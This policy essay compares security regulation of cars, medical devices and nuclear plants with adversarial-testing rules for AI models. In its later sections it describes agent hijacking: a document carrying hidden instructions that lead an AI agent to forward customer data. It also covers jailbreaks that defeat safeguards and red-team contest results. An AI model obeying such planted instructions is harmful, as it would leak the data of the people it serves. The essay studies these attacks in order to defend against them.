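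The Commission took up some of this. Anderson recounts in *Assurance and Sustainability* that the EU gave the advisory role to its existing cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in 2019. A technical standard partly covered the duty to make products patchable, though it didn't let a customs officer in Rotterdam send a container of toys back to China. Another law required firms to maintain, for at least two years, the software in the goods they sell. Officials judged it too hard at the time to extend product liability to services, which left a loophole that Leverett and colleagues had pointed out. A company could perhaps escape liability for a safety-critical function by moving it from the device to an online server.

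### The Jeep recall

Congress created the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) after Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s. The agency at first believed that crash tests would be enough, but found that it also had to force manufacturers to recall dangerous cars. A recall of millions of vehicles hurts shareholders more than one customer's lawsuit does.

Recalls also proved useful against hackers. In July 2015, two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, showed that they could take control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet and switch off its engine while it was moving (Fortune, 2015). Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles within days.

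The company had known about the weakness for a year and a half. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American arm, reports in its chronology that an outside firm's penetration test found a potential vulnerability in two models of radio in January 2014. The adversarial test had worked, but nothing ensured that the repair reached customers' cars. The company released a patch before the public demonstration, but according to eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*, owners had to download it themselves or take the car to a dealer.

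Accounts differ on why this became a recall. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) cites a report that the company acted under government pressure. The company's own account, *Unhacking the hack* (Stellantis North America, 2015), says it approached NHTSA itself and chose a recall so that more owners would hear about the patch. Both could be true. The timing suggests that publicity mattered, since NHTSA received the researchers' report on 20 July and the company filed the recall on 23 July.

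NHTSA opened an inquiry the next day into whether the repair worked and whether the company had fitted similar radios to other vehicles. The company then added 7,810 Jeep Renegades to the recall, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume*. The table shows how quickly the original recall reached owners. Its figures come from the 2016 and 2017 editions of NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461*.

| Date of report | Vehicles repaired | Share of recall |
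|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| January 2016 | 967,732 | 68% |
| July 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| October 2016 | 1,359,882 | 96% |
| July 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

This would be a very good record for a mechanical defect. But a year after the recall began, about 280,000 vehicles still lacked the patch, and an attacker who can reach cars over a network could concentrate on those. CISA's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles (FCA) Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015) explains that the attack needed access to Sprint's mobile network and that Sprint blocked the route. The block worked much faster than the recall and also protected vehicles whose owners never installed the patch. NHTSA had no record of any crash or injury from the flaw.

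Recall paperwork was still designed for accidental defects. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) gives the company's estimate of the percentage of recalled vehicles that have the defect, which was 1%. Such an estimate is useful for a batch of weak bolts. If the recalled cars all had the same faulty radio software, the true share was presumably close to 100%, while the share that would ever fail by chance was close to zero. Neither number is much help in judging what an attacker could do.

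A physical recall can cost billions of dollars, so regulators reserve it for serious hazards. Leverett and colleagues also conclude that if a company can send out a patch for a few million, regulators should start to demand repairs for hazards that cause only millions in damage.

### What UN Regulation 155 examines

A United Nations body sets vehicle rules for Europe, Japan, Korea, Australia and others, but not for the United States or China. It was still drafting security rules in 2020. The current rules, *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), require manufacturers to pass two examinations.

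The first is of the company, which must show a national approval authority that it has a cyber security management system, a set of processes for finding risks, testing vehicles, watching for attacks and responding to them. The certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can check at any time that the company still complies, and must withdraw the certificate if it doesn't.

The second examination covers each type of vehicle and consists mostly of reading documents. The authority or its technical service checks the maker's risk assessment, test results and protective measures, and how the maker manages risks from suppliers. It then tests a sample of those measures on a real vehicle, focusing on the risks that the maker's assessment rates as high. The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment isn't exhaustive, if the maker hasn't protected the vehicle against the risks it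 found, if it hasn't tested those protections properly, or if it hasn't supplied enough information.

The vehicle test therefore mainly confirms that the maker did what it claims. The authority may look beyond the high-rated risks, but the approval procedure does not set a number of days for skilled attackers to look for new weaknesses. If the maker's assessment misses a weakness, the authority could easily miss it too.

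Regulation 155 would probably have made more difference to the Jeep after the 2014 penetration test than before it. The regulation requires carmakers to have processes that ensure they deal with flaws "within a reasonable timeframe", and a company that left a flaw in its cars for 18 months would risk losing its certificate. The regulation doesn't define "reasonable", so the risk depends largely on how strict the authority is.

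The regulation is more ambitious about old cars. The management system must cover a vehicle type until no vehicle of that type is left on the road. Leverett and colleagues had asked how anyone would patch a 25-year-old Land Rover that had spent ten years in the British countryside before going to Kenya. Testing patches for old models requires keeping their test rigs, which cost from $50,000 each and which manufacturers prefer to rebuild for newer models. Anderson says the industry also resisted liability for patches beyond six years, although the average car lasts about 15. The threat of losing approval is weaker once a manufacturer has stopped building a model, but the manufacturer still needs a valid certificate to get new models approved.

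The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can get approval under Regulation 155, so they have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers. That addresses a weakness, since the Jeep's radio came from another company, Harman. But it may not be enough, because Leverett and colleagues found that vehicle makers often couldn't get suppliers to promise long-term maintenance or hand over the source code.

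Companies could also look for a lenient country, as they did under the Common Criteria. Anderson notes that some smaller European countries let car makers run their own approval tests with an inspector present. National authorities may recognise each other's management certificates, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle rules. But unlike the Common Criteria, Regulation 155 requires each authority to share its methods and minimum standards with the others before its first approval. The others can object, and a UN working party settles disagreements. This sharing should at least make leniency easier to discuss. Italy set out its methods in July 2022, in the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155*.

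UN Regulation 155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to the security company VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. Makers of designs too old to have gone through a certified process could instead show that they had considered security adequately during development. That option closed for new approvals of cars and lorries in July 2024, and closes for motorcycles in July 2029. It's too early to expect much evidence that the regulation has made cars harder to attack. Most cars on the road predate it, and a certificate shows that a company has security processes without measuring how many attacks they stop.

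### Infusion pumps and the paper review

Infusion pumps deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's veins at a set rate. In *Assurance and Sustainability*, Anderson calls them probably the most lethal medical devices in use, with deaths in the low thousands a year in the UK and the low tens of thousands in the United States. Most of the fatal errors he describes involve confusing controls. He shows two pumps, both named BodyGuard 545. A nurse increases the dose by pressing 2 on one and 5 on the other. A hospital may have pumps from half a dozen companies, all with different controls.

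These totals are rough, because patients on infusion pumps are often very ill and many accidental deaths go unnoticed. But a nurse who tried both BodyGuard pumps would find the problem in a minute. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had little chance of finding it. Anderson reports that the agency's engineers spent about half a day on each device and worked from documents, without the device. That is about a twentieth of the time his own team had for a shop's burglar alarm. Usability was also outside the FDA's scope, which Anderson has heard resulted from industry lobbying.

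The FDA reacted quite differently to the risk of an attack. In 2015 it told hospitals to stop using the Hospira Symbiq infusion pump, a year after a researcher had shown that someone could get into it over Wi-Fi and change the dose. Leverett and colleagues knew of no hospital death caused by a cyberattack, and of no infusion pump that the FDA had recalled for confusing controls. They also say the agency was unwilling to investigate further, although researchers had found similar issues in at least 300 other devices. Anderson's later chapter says more than 300 models had only safety problems, so it isn't clear how many an attacker could have exploited.

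The FDA's priorities look odd if judged by past deaths. Anderson suggests they are partly defensible because an opponent can deliberately trigger even a very rare fault. A hacker might also be able to change the dose on many pumps at once, whereas nurses make mistakes one at a time. These risks justify acting on the Symbiq before anyone died, but they don't justify ignoring the confusing controls.

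Patching a medical device can be dangerous. The FDA later recalled 465,000 St Jude pacemakers for a software update, and patients had to go to hospital for it because there was a small risk that the update would make the device fail. The report that prompted the recall was controversial because the investment firm promoting it had bet that St Jude's share price would fall. A financial motive doesn't make a flaw less real, but a regulator that relies on outsiders to find flaws will sometimes have to deal with people who stand to profit from publicizing them.

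Manufacturers and hospitals also disagreed about who was responsible for security. Manufacturers wanted hospitals to block attacks with firewalls, while hospitals wanted devices that nobody could hack. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, wrote its own security requirements for suppliers, but few hospitals can afford to do this.

Legislators have since made security a condition of sale. In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act turned what had been FDA guidance into a legal duty. The EU's revised rules, due to apply from 2021, require makers to follow the state of the art in information security and to protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them working properly. These duties give regulators stronger grounds to reject a device. But they don't by themselves give the reviewer a pump to test, and a reviewer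 who spends half a day on a longer file might not find much more.

### How quickly the regulators moved

In both industries, the regulator acted on a specific product fairly soon after outsiders showed they could hack it. The Jeep recall came within days of the researchers' report to NHTSA, and the Symbiq warning came within about a year of outsiders showing the problem. General rules took far longer. Regulation 155 began to cover every new vehicle in the EU nine years after the Jeep demonstration, and the EU's device rules were due six years after the Symbiq warning.

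For cars, Regulation 155 requires approval authorities to have staff with security skills and makes patching and monitoring a condition of the manufacturer's licence to sell. The EU's medical device rules put more emphasis on evidence from use, with compulsory monitoring after sale and a public database of anonymised incident reports. This addressed an important gap, because under the earlier rules the bodies that approved devices in Europe had no authority to demand studies of how the devices performed after approval.

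Neither industry has security data comparable to accident statistics. Roads became safer partly because insurers, local authorities and car makers could all see where and how people crashed. Leverett and colleagues want regulators to publish how often researchers find flaws in each product and how quickly the maker fixes them. A rising number of flaws could mean either worse products or better testers. Repair times are easier to interpret, and the Jeep figures show that a regulator can collect them.

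### What would work for AI models

The most useful idea for AI is probably to examine the company and the product separately. A certificate for the maker's processes can stay valid through many patches, unlike a Common Criteria certificate. A regulator could license the way a company tests, monitors and repairs its models, and run its own tests only on major releases. This would work only if the regulator could also attack the models itself. Otherwise the company's own list of risks would guide the tests, which is the weakest part of Regulation 155.

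Leverett and colleagues' proposed rule could also help. Under it, a company couldn't call a flaw unforeseeable if a tool that would have found it existed before the product's release. AI developers would then have to try every published attack. The rule is limited, though, because new attacks succeeded far more often than published ones in CAISI's hijacking tests.

A duty to patch would be harder to copy for language models. When researchers discover a common type of programming error, software companies can often use automated tools to find and fix every similar error in their code. Developers of language models don't yet seem to have an equivalent for prompt injection. They can make attacks less likely to succeed, but attackers succeeded at least once against every model in CAISI's public contest. Because a complete fix may not be achievable, the duty would need a target, such as a maximum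 attack success rate after a set number of attempts.

Car and device regulators also know roughly what they are trying to prevent, such as brakes that fail or a pump that delivers the wrong dose. The risks of a general-purpose model depend much more on how it is used. For this reason, the Microsoft project that published Baker's verdict on cybersecurity standards compared AI with genome editing and nanotechnology, and found that experts in those fields struggled to set risk thresholds in the abstract. A regulator could examine an AI agent that answers a shop's email much as it would examine a car, but it would have more trouble with the underlying model, which thousands of other companies may use for other purposes.

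AI regulators would also need a new definition of the unit they approve. Under Regulation 155, two cars belong to the same type if they share a manufacturer's designation and the essential features of their electronics and outside connections. Retraining can change how an AI model responds to attack without changing its architecture or connections. Under the car definition, a developer could keep the same name and present the retrained model as an already approved type.

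## What do inspections that stage real attacks achieve?

An authority that approves cars under Regulation 155 mostly reads the manufacturer's documents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, also arranges mock attacks on them. The attackers carry laser gear and guns that fire blanks, and the plant's guards try to stop them before they reach the equipment that protects the reactor. The NRC has run these "force-on-force" exercises since 1982.

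Inspections that stage attacks could find flaws, lead plants to fix them, and make real attacks rarer. Each effect can occur without the next, and the evidence from nuclear plants is much stronger for some than for others.

### How strong should the attackers be?

The NRC sets the attackers' strength in its design basis threat, a legally binding threat model that lists the characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics a plant must be able to defend against. A plant that can stop the listed attack has met its duty, even if a slightly larger attack would succeed.

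In 2006, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined how the NRC had revised the list after the attacks of September 11, 2001. NRC staff based their recommendations on intelligence about terrorists, and the commissioners decided by majority vote. They increased the number of attackers and the size of the vehicle bomb. But they removed two weapons the staff had wanted to include, although the staff had strong evidence for both. One had been found in weapons caches inside the United States and the other in captured terrorist training videos.

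NRC rules don't require plants to defend against an "enemy of the United States", and the commissioners thought there was a limit to what a private guard force could reasonably do. They left attacks from the air to the federal government, for example. Some limit is sensible, since few people would want an electricity company to own anti-aircraft missiles. GAO complained that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable, and hadn't said whether cost was one of them. One commissioner told GAO that he had supported including a weapon because he considered the defence against it affordable. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

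A regulator could avoid some of this confusion by keeping one list of the attackers that intelligence analysts expect and another of the attackers that the company must stop. The government would be responsible for dealing with any attackers who are only on the first list.

### How a mock attack works

The NRC tests each plant at least once every three years. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the procedure as of 2025. In the first week, inspectors tour the site, study its defences and play out attacks on a model of the facility. They write scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with help from serving members of US Special Operations Command.

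The mock attackers then turn the scenarios into detailed plans and rehearse them. The plant also receives the plans, because its staff have to prepare the simulations and the paperwork for the controllers, who act as referees. According to background material that NRC staff wrote for the commissioners in 2026, the plant can use these two weeks to challenge anything it considers unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. The inspectors then return for the exercise, during which a second group of guards stays out of the mock fight and protects the plant.

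The attackers' goal is a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain the pool that holds spent fuel. If the attackers simulate destroying or disabling the whole set, the plant loses and the NRC calls the result "ineffective". If they get only part of the set, the result is "marginal". The result is "indeterminate" if something spoiled the exercise, such as a referee's mistake or guards who won by doing something their plan and training didn't include.

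Both sides in a staged attack know in advance what counts as losing, whereas the critics and security specialists who disagree about a chatbot's naive bomb-making instructions have no agreed definition of failure.

### How often the attackers win

*The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) gives the results of the NRC's 1990s programme. Lyman is director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and has pressed for tougher tests for more than twenty years. The 2014 figure comes from Power Magazine's *Nuclear Power Plant Security Forces Fare Better on Inspections than TSA Agents*, and the 2024 figure from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for that year.

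| Period | Tests | Attackers won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1998 (Lyman) | 57 plants | 27 | 47% |
| 2014 (Power Magazine) | 23 exercises | 1 | 4% |
| 2024 (NRC) | 38 exercises | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 (NRC) | 33 exercises | 2 | 6% |

The early figure counts plants and the later ones count exercises, so the real improvement is somewhat smaller than it looks. Changes to the attacking teams also complicate the comparison. The NRC gave them more people after 2001, which should have made them harder to stop, but it also let the industry take over supplying the attackers, which may have had the opposite effect. The drop is still large, and Lyman, a critic of the industry, agrees that security has improved significantly since the 1990s.

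He adds that about 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year. The NRC's reports for 2024 and 2025 show two losses in 37 inspections. If the losses happened at different plants, that is about 5%, the bottom of his range.

From 2018 to 2025, yearly losses ranged from zero to two, a number the NRC describes as stable. The counts are too small to show much else. In 2024, for example, the guards clearly won 34 exercises and the other four were indeterminate. By the rule of three, 34 wins without a loss are compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 9%.

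A single plant's record is even less informative. A plant that would lose three out of ten attacks has a 49% chance of winning two exercises in a row, and a 70% chance of winning a single exercise. The NRC has nevertheless reduced the number of exercises it leads at each inspection from three to two, and then, from January 2026, to one.

These exercises find flaws that other inspections miss. NRC staff write that weaknesses have become less common over the years, but that the exercises still reveal some that inspectors can't readily see in security plans. For example, inspectors noticed that guards needed to move differently and identify targets better to avoid shooting each other, which a written plan would be unlikely to show. The staff were assessing their own programme, but their praise is more credible because they wrote it in support of a paper that proposed spending far less time on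 the programme.

### Giving notice

Plant owners know in advance when a staged attack will happen. Lyman reports that owners in the 1990s strengthened their security before the tests, and almost half of the plants still lost. A loss despite advance warning is strong evidence of a weakness. Real attackers give no warning, so a win is weaker evidence of good security.

Some notice is probably unavoidable, since a surprise assault on guards with loaded guns could easily kill someone. But the guards only need to know that an exercise is happening, while the staff who set up the simulations also need to know the attackers' route. The test therefore relies on the plant to keep those staff from telling the guards the route, even though the plant has an interest in the guards winning.

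Testers can surprise an airport checkpoint more safely than a nuclear site, by posing as passengers who carry a mock bomb. In June 2015, news reports said US airport screeners had failed 95% of tests with mock explosives and banned weapons. Power Magazine compared this with the single loss in 23 nuclear exercises and called the nuclear result reassuring, though it acknowledged that the methods differed.

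The difference in methods may explain much of the gap. Nuclear guards know roughly when the attack will come and have time to prepare, while a screener has to notice one bag among thousands on an ordinary shift. The airport method is therefore better for a regulator who wants to know how a defence works on a normal day. The 95% figure also shows that a surprise test can find a serious problem, but it doesn't show whether screening later improved.

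### Who plays the attackers?

In the 1990s the NRC provided the mock attackers itself, according to Lyman. Two industry teams now do most of this work. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the trade association that lobbies for the plants, manages one, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. In 2019 the commissioners agreed to let other companies set up teams, subject to approval by NRC staff.

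NRC staff describe the attackers as independent and list them among the programme's protections against conflicts of interest. That description is generous, because the industry's lobbying group manages the team. The NRC does have other protections. Its inspectors have written the scenarios, and they and military advisers watch the team for signs of poor preparation or bias. The NRC also supplies the laser gear, which has to meet a government standard.

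No published evidence shows that the attackers hold back. But they win so rarely that outsiders would have trouble telling whether the attackers aren't trying or the guards are excellent. The NRC could investigate this by having a military team repeat some of the attacks. If the military team won much more often, the original attackers would be the reason for the low win rate.

### Do plants fix what the attackers find?

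After losing a staged attack, the plant adds temporary protection where needed while it works on a permanent repair. It has to record the problem in its corrective-action programme, and NRC inspectors later check a sample of the repairs.

The penalty for losing is mild. The NRC rated all eight losses between 2018 and 2025 "Green", the lowest of four ratings, which means very low security significance and no further action by the regulator once the plant has corrected the problem. This seems odd for an exercise in which the attackers got everything they needed to damage the reactor core. The staff point out that simulations and time-outs can distort an exercise, but the NRC already has the "indeterminate" category for exercises spoiled by such problems, so they don't fully explain why the remaining losses get the lowest rating.

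GAO visited four plants after the NRC strengthened the design basis threat and found that they had added cameras, bullet-resistant positions, guards and vehicle barriers, including boulders weighing up to seven tons. The plants did most of this work to meet the new rules, not because they had lost a particular mock attack. These exercises still mattered, because plants could design their own defences as long as these met NRC requirements and held up in a mock attack. GAO also noted that inspections had found changes that fell short of the requirements.

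Outsiders can't easily check repairs at individual plants. The NRC puts the details of each exercise in a non-public part of its annual report to Congress so that attackers can't use them. This is reasonable, but the public can't see whether a plant that lost an exercise has since won a repeat exercise. The best public evidence that plants fix their flaws is the long-term fall in the loss rate, which is subject to the comparison problems described above.

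The 1990s programme also shows that a regulator can respond to bad results by stopping the test. Lyman writes that the industry, embarrassed by the 47% failure rate, pressed the NRC to end the programme, and that the NRC did so in summer 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the testing team, formally objected, and other staff supported him. When the NRC's managers refused to change their minds, the dissenters went to the press, and the NRC had to restore the tests.

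The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman thinks the NRC would have accepted the plan if the September 11 attacks hadn't made it politically impossible. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to evaluate plants with force-on-force exercises at least every three years and to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results.

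### Letting plants test themselves

A version of the industry's plan returned in 2026. President Trump had ordered the NRC in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry, and two months later the Nuclear Energy Institute recommended ending NRC-led exercises. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) instead proposed two NRC-led exercises per inspection, because a single exercise can end quickly or test only one line of attack. It also proposed letting plants write the detailed scenarios, while the NRC would choose the targets and the direction of attack and approve the finished scenarios.

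In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners accepted the larger role for plants but kept one NRC-led exercise through the current three-year cycle, which ends in 2028. After that, the NRC will only observe a single exercise that the plant conducts itself.

The commissioners also approved a change in how the NRC describes results, to focus on learning and correcting weaknesses. The staff had proposed dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective" and no longer treating a loss as a violation in itself. They argued that the labels encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over the scenarios. If losing isn't a violation, a plant might agree to a harder test and be more honest about what went wrong. Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report on the decision, quotes the NRC as saying that ending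 pass-or-fail results greatly reduces concerns about conflicts of interest.

This argument has some merit, but a plant that finds a weakness still has to pay to fix it, so it can save money by choosing a scenario it expects to handle well, whether or not anyone records a loss. Lyman compares the planned exercises to professional wrestling. The staff's list of drawbacks is milder, but it includes uneven scenarios and the perception that plants would be less accountable.

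The staff modelled the plants' larger role partly on emergency drills, in which plants already write their own scenarios. Those drills prepare for accidents, but an attacker, unlike an accident, might well seek out a weak point that the drill didn't examine. The staff also plan to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly and to review them in other inspections instead. That would save time, but real attackers would have no reason to avoid those tactics.

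The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the revised security inspections as a whole will need about half the resources they did before. The staff's estimates imply that an NRC-led inspection with one mock attack would take 112 to 176 hours of inspectors' time, down from 393.

The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if they see a significant decline in performance. That will be harder without formal verdicts on exercises, which the staff's proposal would end. The annual report to Congress would change accordingly, so the record of losses that shows how plants have performed since the 1990s would stop. The NRC could have kept that record while removing the penalty for losing.

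### Do real attacks become rarer?

Armed assaults on nuclear plants are too rare for anyone to detect a change in their number. The exercises may have deterred some attackers, but the loss rate can't show this because it measures what happens after an attack starts.

One case suggests that deterrence depends on what attackers believe. Lyman cites the official 9/11 Commission's finding that al Qaeda operatives considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because they thought the airspace around it was protected. The airspace was not protected, so a mistaken belief may have helped to save the plant, and force-on-force exercises played no part. The attackers also chose other targets, so even successful deterrence at one site may do little to reduce the total number of attacks.

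### What AI regulators could copy

An inspector could attack an AI developer by sending hostile inputs to its model, or by trying to break into the company and steal the model. The strictest system outlined in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) includes the second kind of attack, in the form of independent government penetration testing.

Tests of AI models avoid some of the NRC's difficulties. A nuclear plant has faced one to three NRC-led mock attacks every three years, while the models in CAISI's public contest faced thousands of attempts each on average. An AI regulator could therefore estimate how often attacks on one product succeed, which the NRC can't do for one plant. It could also use an ordinary customer account to test a public chatbot without notice, whereas guards might shoot the testers in an unannounced mock attack on a plant.

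A staged break-in at the company would be more like a force-on-force exercise. It would probably be expensive and infrequent, and the company would need some warning to keep the test from damaging its systems. The regulator would also have to decide which attackers a private company must stop. A foreign intelligence service might be too strong for most AI developers, as an air attack is for a nuclear plant's guards. If the rules leave such attackers out, a company that passes has not shown that it can resist them, and someone else has to defend against them.

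## What adversarial testing do AI standards and laws require?

Most of the main AI standards and laws require companies to test their systems against attack, but let each company decide which attackers to test against and what result is good enough. The NRC, by contrast, decides which attackers a nuclear plant must be able to stop, and then stages attacks to check.

### NIST's voluntary guidance

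The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, has published a taxonomy of attacks on AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into types, such as poisoning the data that a model learns from, so that later standards and practice guides can share a common language. Testers can use the taxonomy to check a test plan for missing types of attack, but not to decide whether a system has passed.

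NIST's other work in this area includes guidance on evaluating models and managing misuse, overlays that adapt its general security controls to AI, a Cyber AI Profile and an AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST isn't a regulator, so none of this binds companies by itself, but lawmakers can give its documents legal weight. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi describes a 2018 Ohio law that shields businesses from liability for data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

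### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, and two of its articles deal with attacks. Article 15 will require providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to make those systems resilient against outsiders who try to change the systems' behavior. The article leaves the details of testing to technical standards.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce any "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that come with the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission can inspect these models and fine their providers.

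Companies can show that they comply with Article 55 by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, though this isn't conclusive proof. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the Code's Safety and Security chapter. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to show compliance in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed must identify the systemic risks, test the model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended exploration for unexpected behaviour. Red teaming is only one of the suggested methods, but the company's safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or retraining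 that removes them. That would be hard to show without attacking the safeguards.

The Code doesn't define "sufficiently", but it requires testers to be about as capable as the people likely to misuse the model, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains. If likely misusers would retrain a model or connect it to other software, testers may need to do the same. This requirement is more useful than a fixed list of attacks because the test has to get harder as attackers improve.

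Companies must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exemptions, one for models already shown to be about as safe as a comparable model and one for companies that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Without such access, they may learn only that a filter blocked them, not what the model could do if someone got past the filter.

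The second exemption may become more important. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered, but warned that the threshold might include hundreds of models within a few years. Skilled evaluators could then be hard to find.

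Outside testing continues after release. Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access and can't retaliate against those who follow the rules. Except in unusual cases, a company can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days.

The company also reports to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can interpret the results. Five examples can show what a test was like, but they would usually miss rare failures. If 1% of the answers were harmful, five random examples would include a harmful one only about 5% of the time. The Office can ask for a larger sample.

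Under the Code, each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. For each risk, the company usually defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and explains why the risk is acceptable at the model's current tier. It must add a safety margin in case, for example, someone gets around the safeguards. The company also chooses which attackers its defences against model theft should stop, but it must consider outside attackers who don't work for a government, insiders, and any other attackers it expects.

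### ETSI's baseline for AI security

In December 2025, the European standards body ETSI published a more general standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models*. The standard covers AI systems from design to disposal. It builds on an earlier code from the British government, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. National standards bodies had to adopt it by 30 September 2026, but companies can choose whether to follow it.

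Standards like this one use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers *shall* test every model and system they release, as part of a security assessment. They *should* use independent testers with relevant skills and test again after a major update. A company could therefore meet the testing requirement with its own staff and test only once. The standard sets no minimum number of days or attempts for a test, and no maximum success rate for the attacker.

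Under another ETSI requirement, which looks much stricter, developers and the companies that run AI systems must design them to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". Perhaps no current language model could meet this requirement if it were taken literally, since attackers beat every model in CAISI's public contest at least once. ETSI acknowledges that some risk will remain whatever controls a company applies, so an assessor would have to decide how much resistance is enough.

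In January 2026, ETSI was still developing a companion document on how to assess compliance with the standard, according to techUK. Much of the standard's value for buyers will depend on that document, because without an agreed method, one assessor might accept an afternoon of testing while another might require several weeks.

### The unfinished European standard for high-risk systems

At the Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are writing the "harmonised" standard that supports Article 15. Once the Commission formally recognises such a standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the requirements it covers. Getting the tests right therefore matters more here than in ordinary voluntary guidance.

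The May 2026 draft of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has a testing chapter that deals separately with choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests, and stating what the testers assume the attacker knows. It also covers red teaming and criteria for accepting the result. This is closer to a real threat model than ETSI's general duty to test, because an attacker who knows how a system works will usually need fewer attempts than one who doesn't.

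The draft lets a provider use an alternative if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, as long as the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. That seems sensible because some defences don't exist yet. But it also gives companies a way to avoid expensive tests, so someone has to check whether their reasons are good.

The public consultation on the draft ran until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). AI standards that do well at this stage can now skip the usual formal vote. In that case, the standards bodies will address consultation comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Companies would get a standard sooner, but it might contain flaws that reviewers had already pointed out.

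The international standards are less directly useful to a tester. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work, much as the first examination under Regulation 155 covers a carmaker's processes. ISO/IEC 27090, which was still a draft in May 2026, covers security threats to AI systems. The European draft takes its definition of data poisoning from 27090.

### One attack under three sets of rules

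An outsider could send a company's AI agent a document with hidden instructions to forward customers' data. CAISI calls this agent hijacking, and the European draft calls it indirect prompt injection. Three of the texts treat it quite differently.

| Text | How it covers the attack | What it asks for | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (ETSI) | Mentions it in the introduction as a risk of AI | A security test before release | None |
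| Draft for high-risk systems (CEN-CENELEC) | Defines it, with documents as an example | Adversarial tests that state what the attacker knows | Has a section on acceptance criteria |
| Code of Practice (Samwald and colleagues) | Covers it if it could lead to a systemic risk | State-of-the-art evaluation and robust safeguards | Set by the company |

A company could follow ETSI's standard carefully and still miss this attack. The standard recommends checking that a model's outputs don't give operators or users unintended influence over the system, but someone who sends in a document may be neither. A competent tester would probably think of this person anyway. The standard's most useful protection is its requirement to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs. For example, a thief can't trick an agent into sending the entire customer database if the agent isn't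 able to export it.

The European draft gives testers the clearest description of the attack. But an agent that answers a shop's email probably isn't a high-risk system, so following the standard would be optional for its owner.

The Code requires the most demanding tests, but it covers models rather than the systems that companies build with them. Developers have to consider how others are likely to use a model, but only where this affects systemic risks. Those risks might include an attack that took over agents in thousands of companies at once, but are unlikely to include the theft of one shop's customer list by a fraudster.

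The shop's system could therefore go untested, because the developer tests the model for very large harms, while the shop connects it to an inbox and a customer database that the developer has never seen. ETSI's standard covers this situation best, since it requires the company running the system to test it before use, with the developer's support. But the standard is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

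### What would a pass mark show?

China's security standard for generative AI is more numerical, with question banks, sample sizes and pass marks. Numbers make a test easier to repeat, and developers know in advance what they have to achieve.

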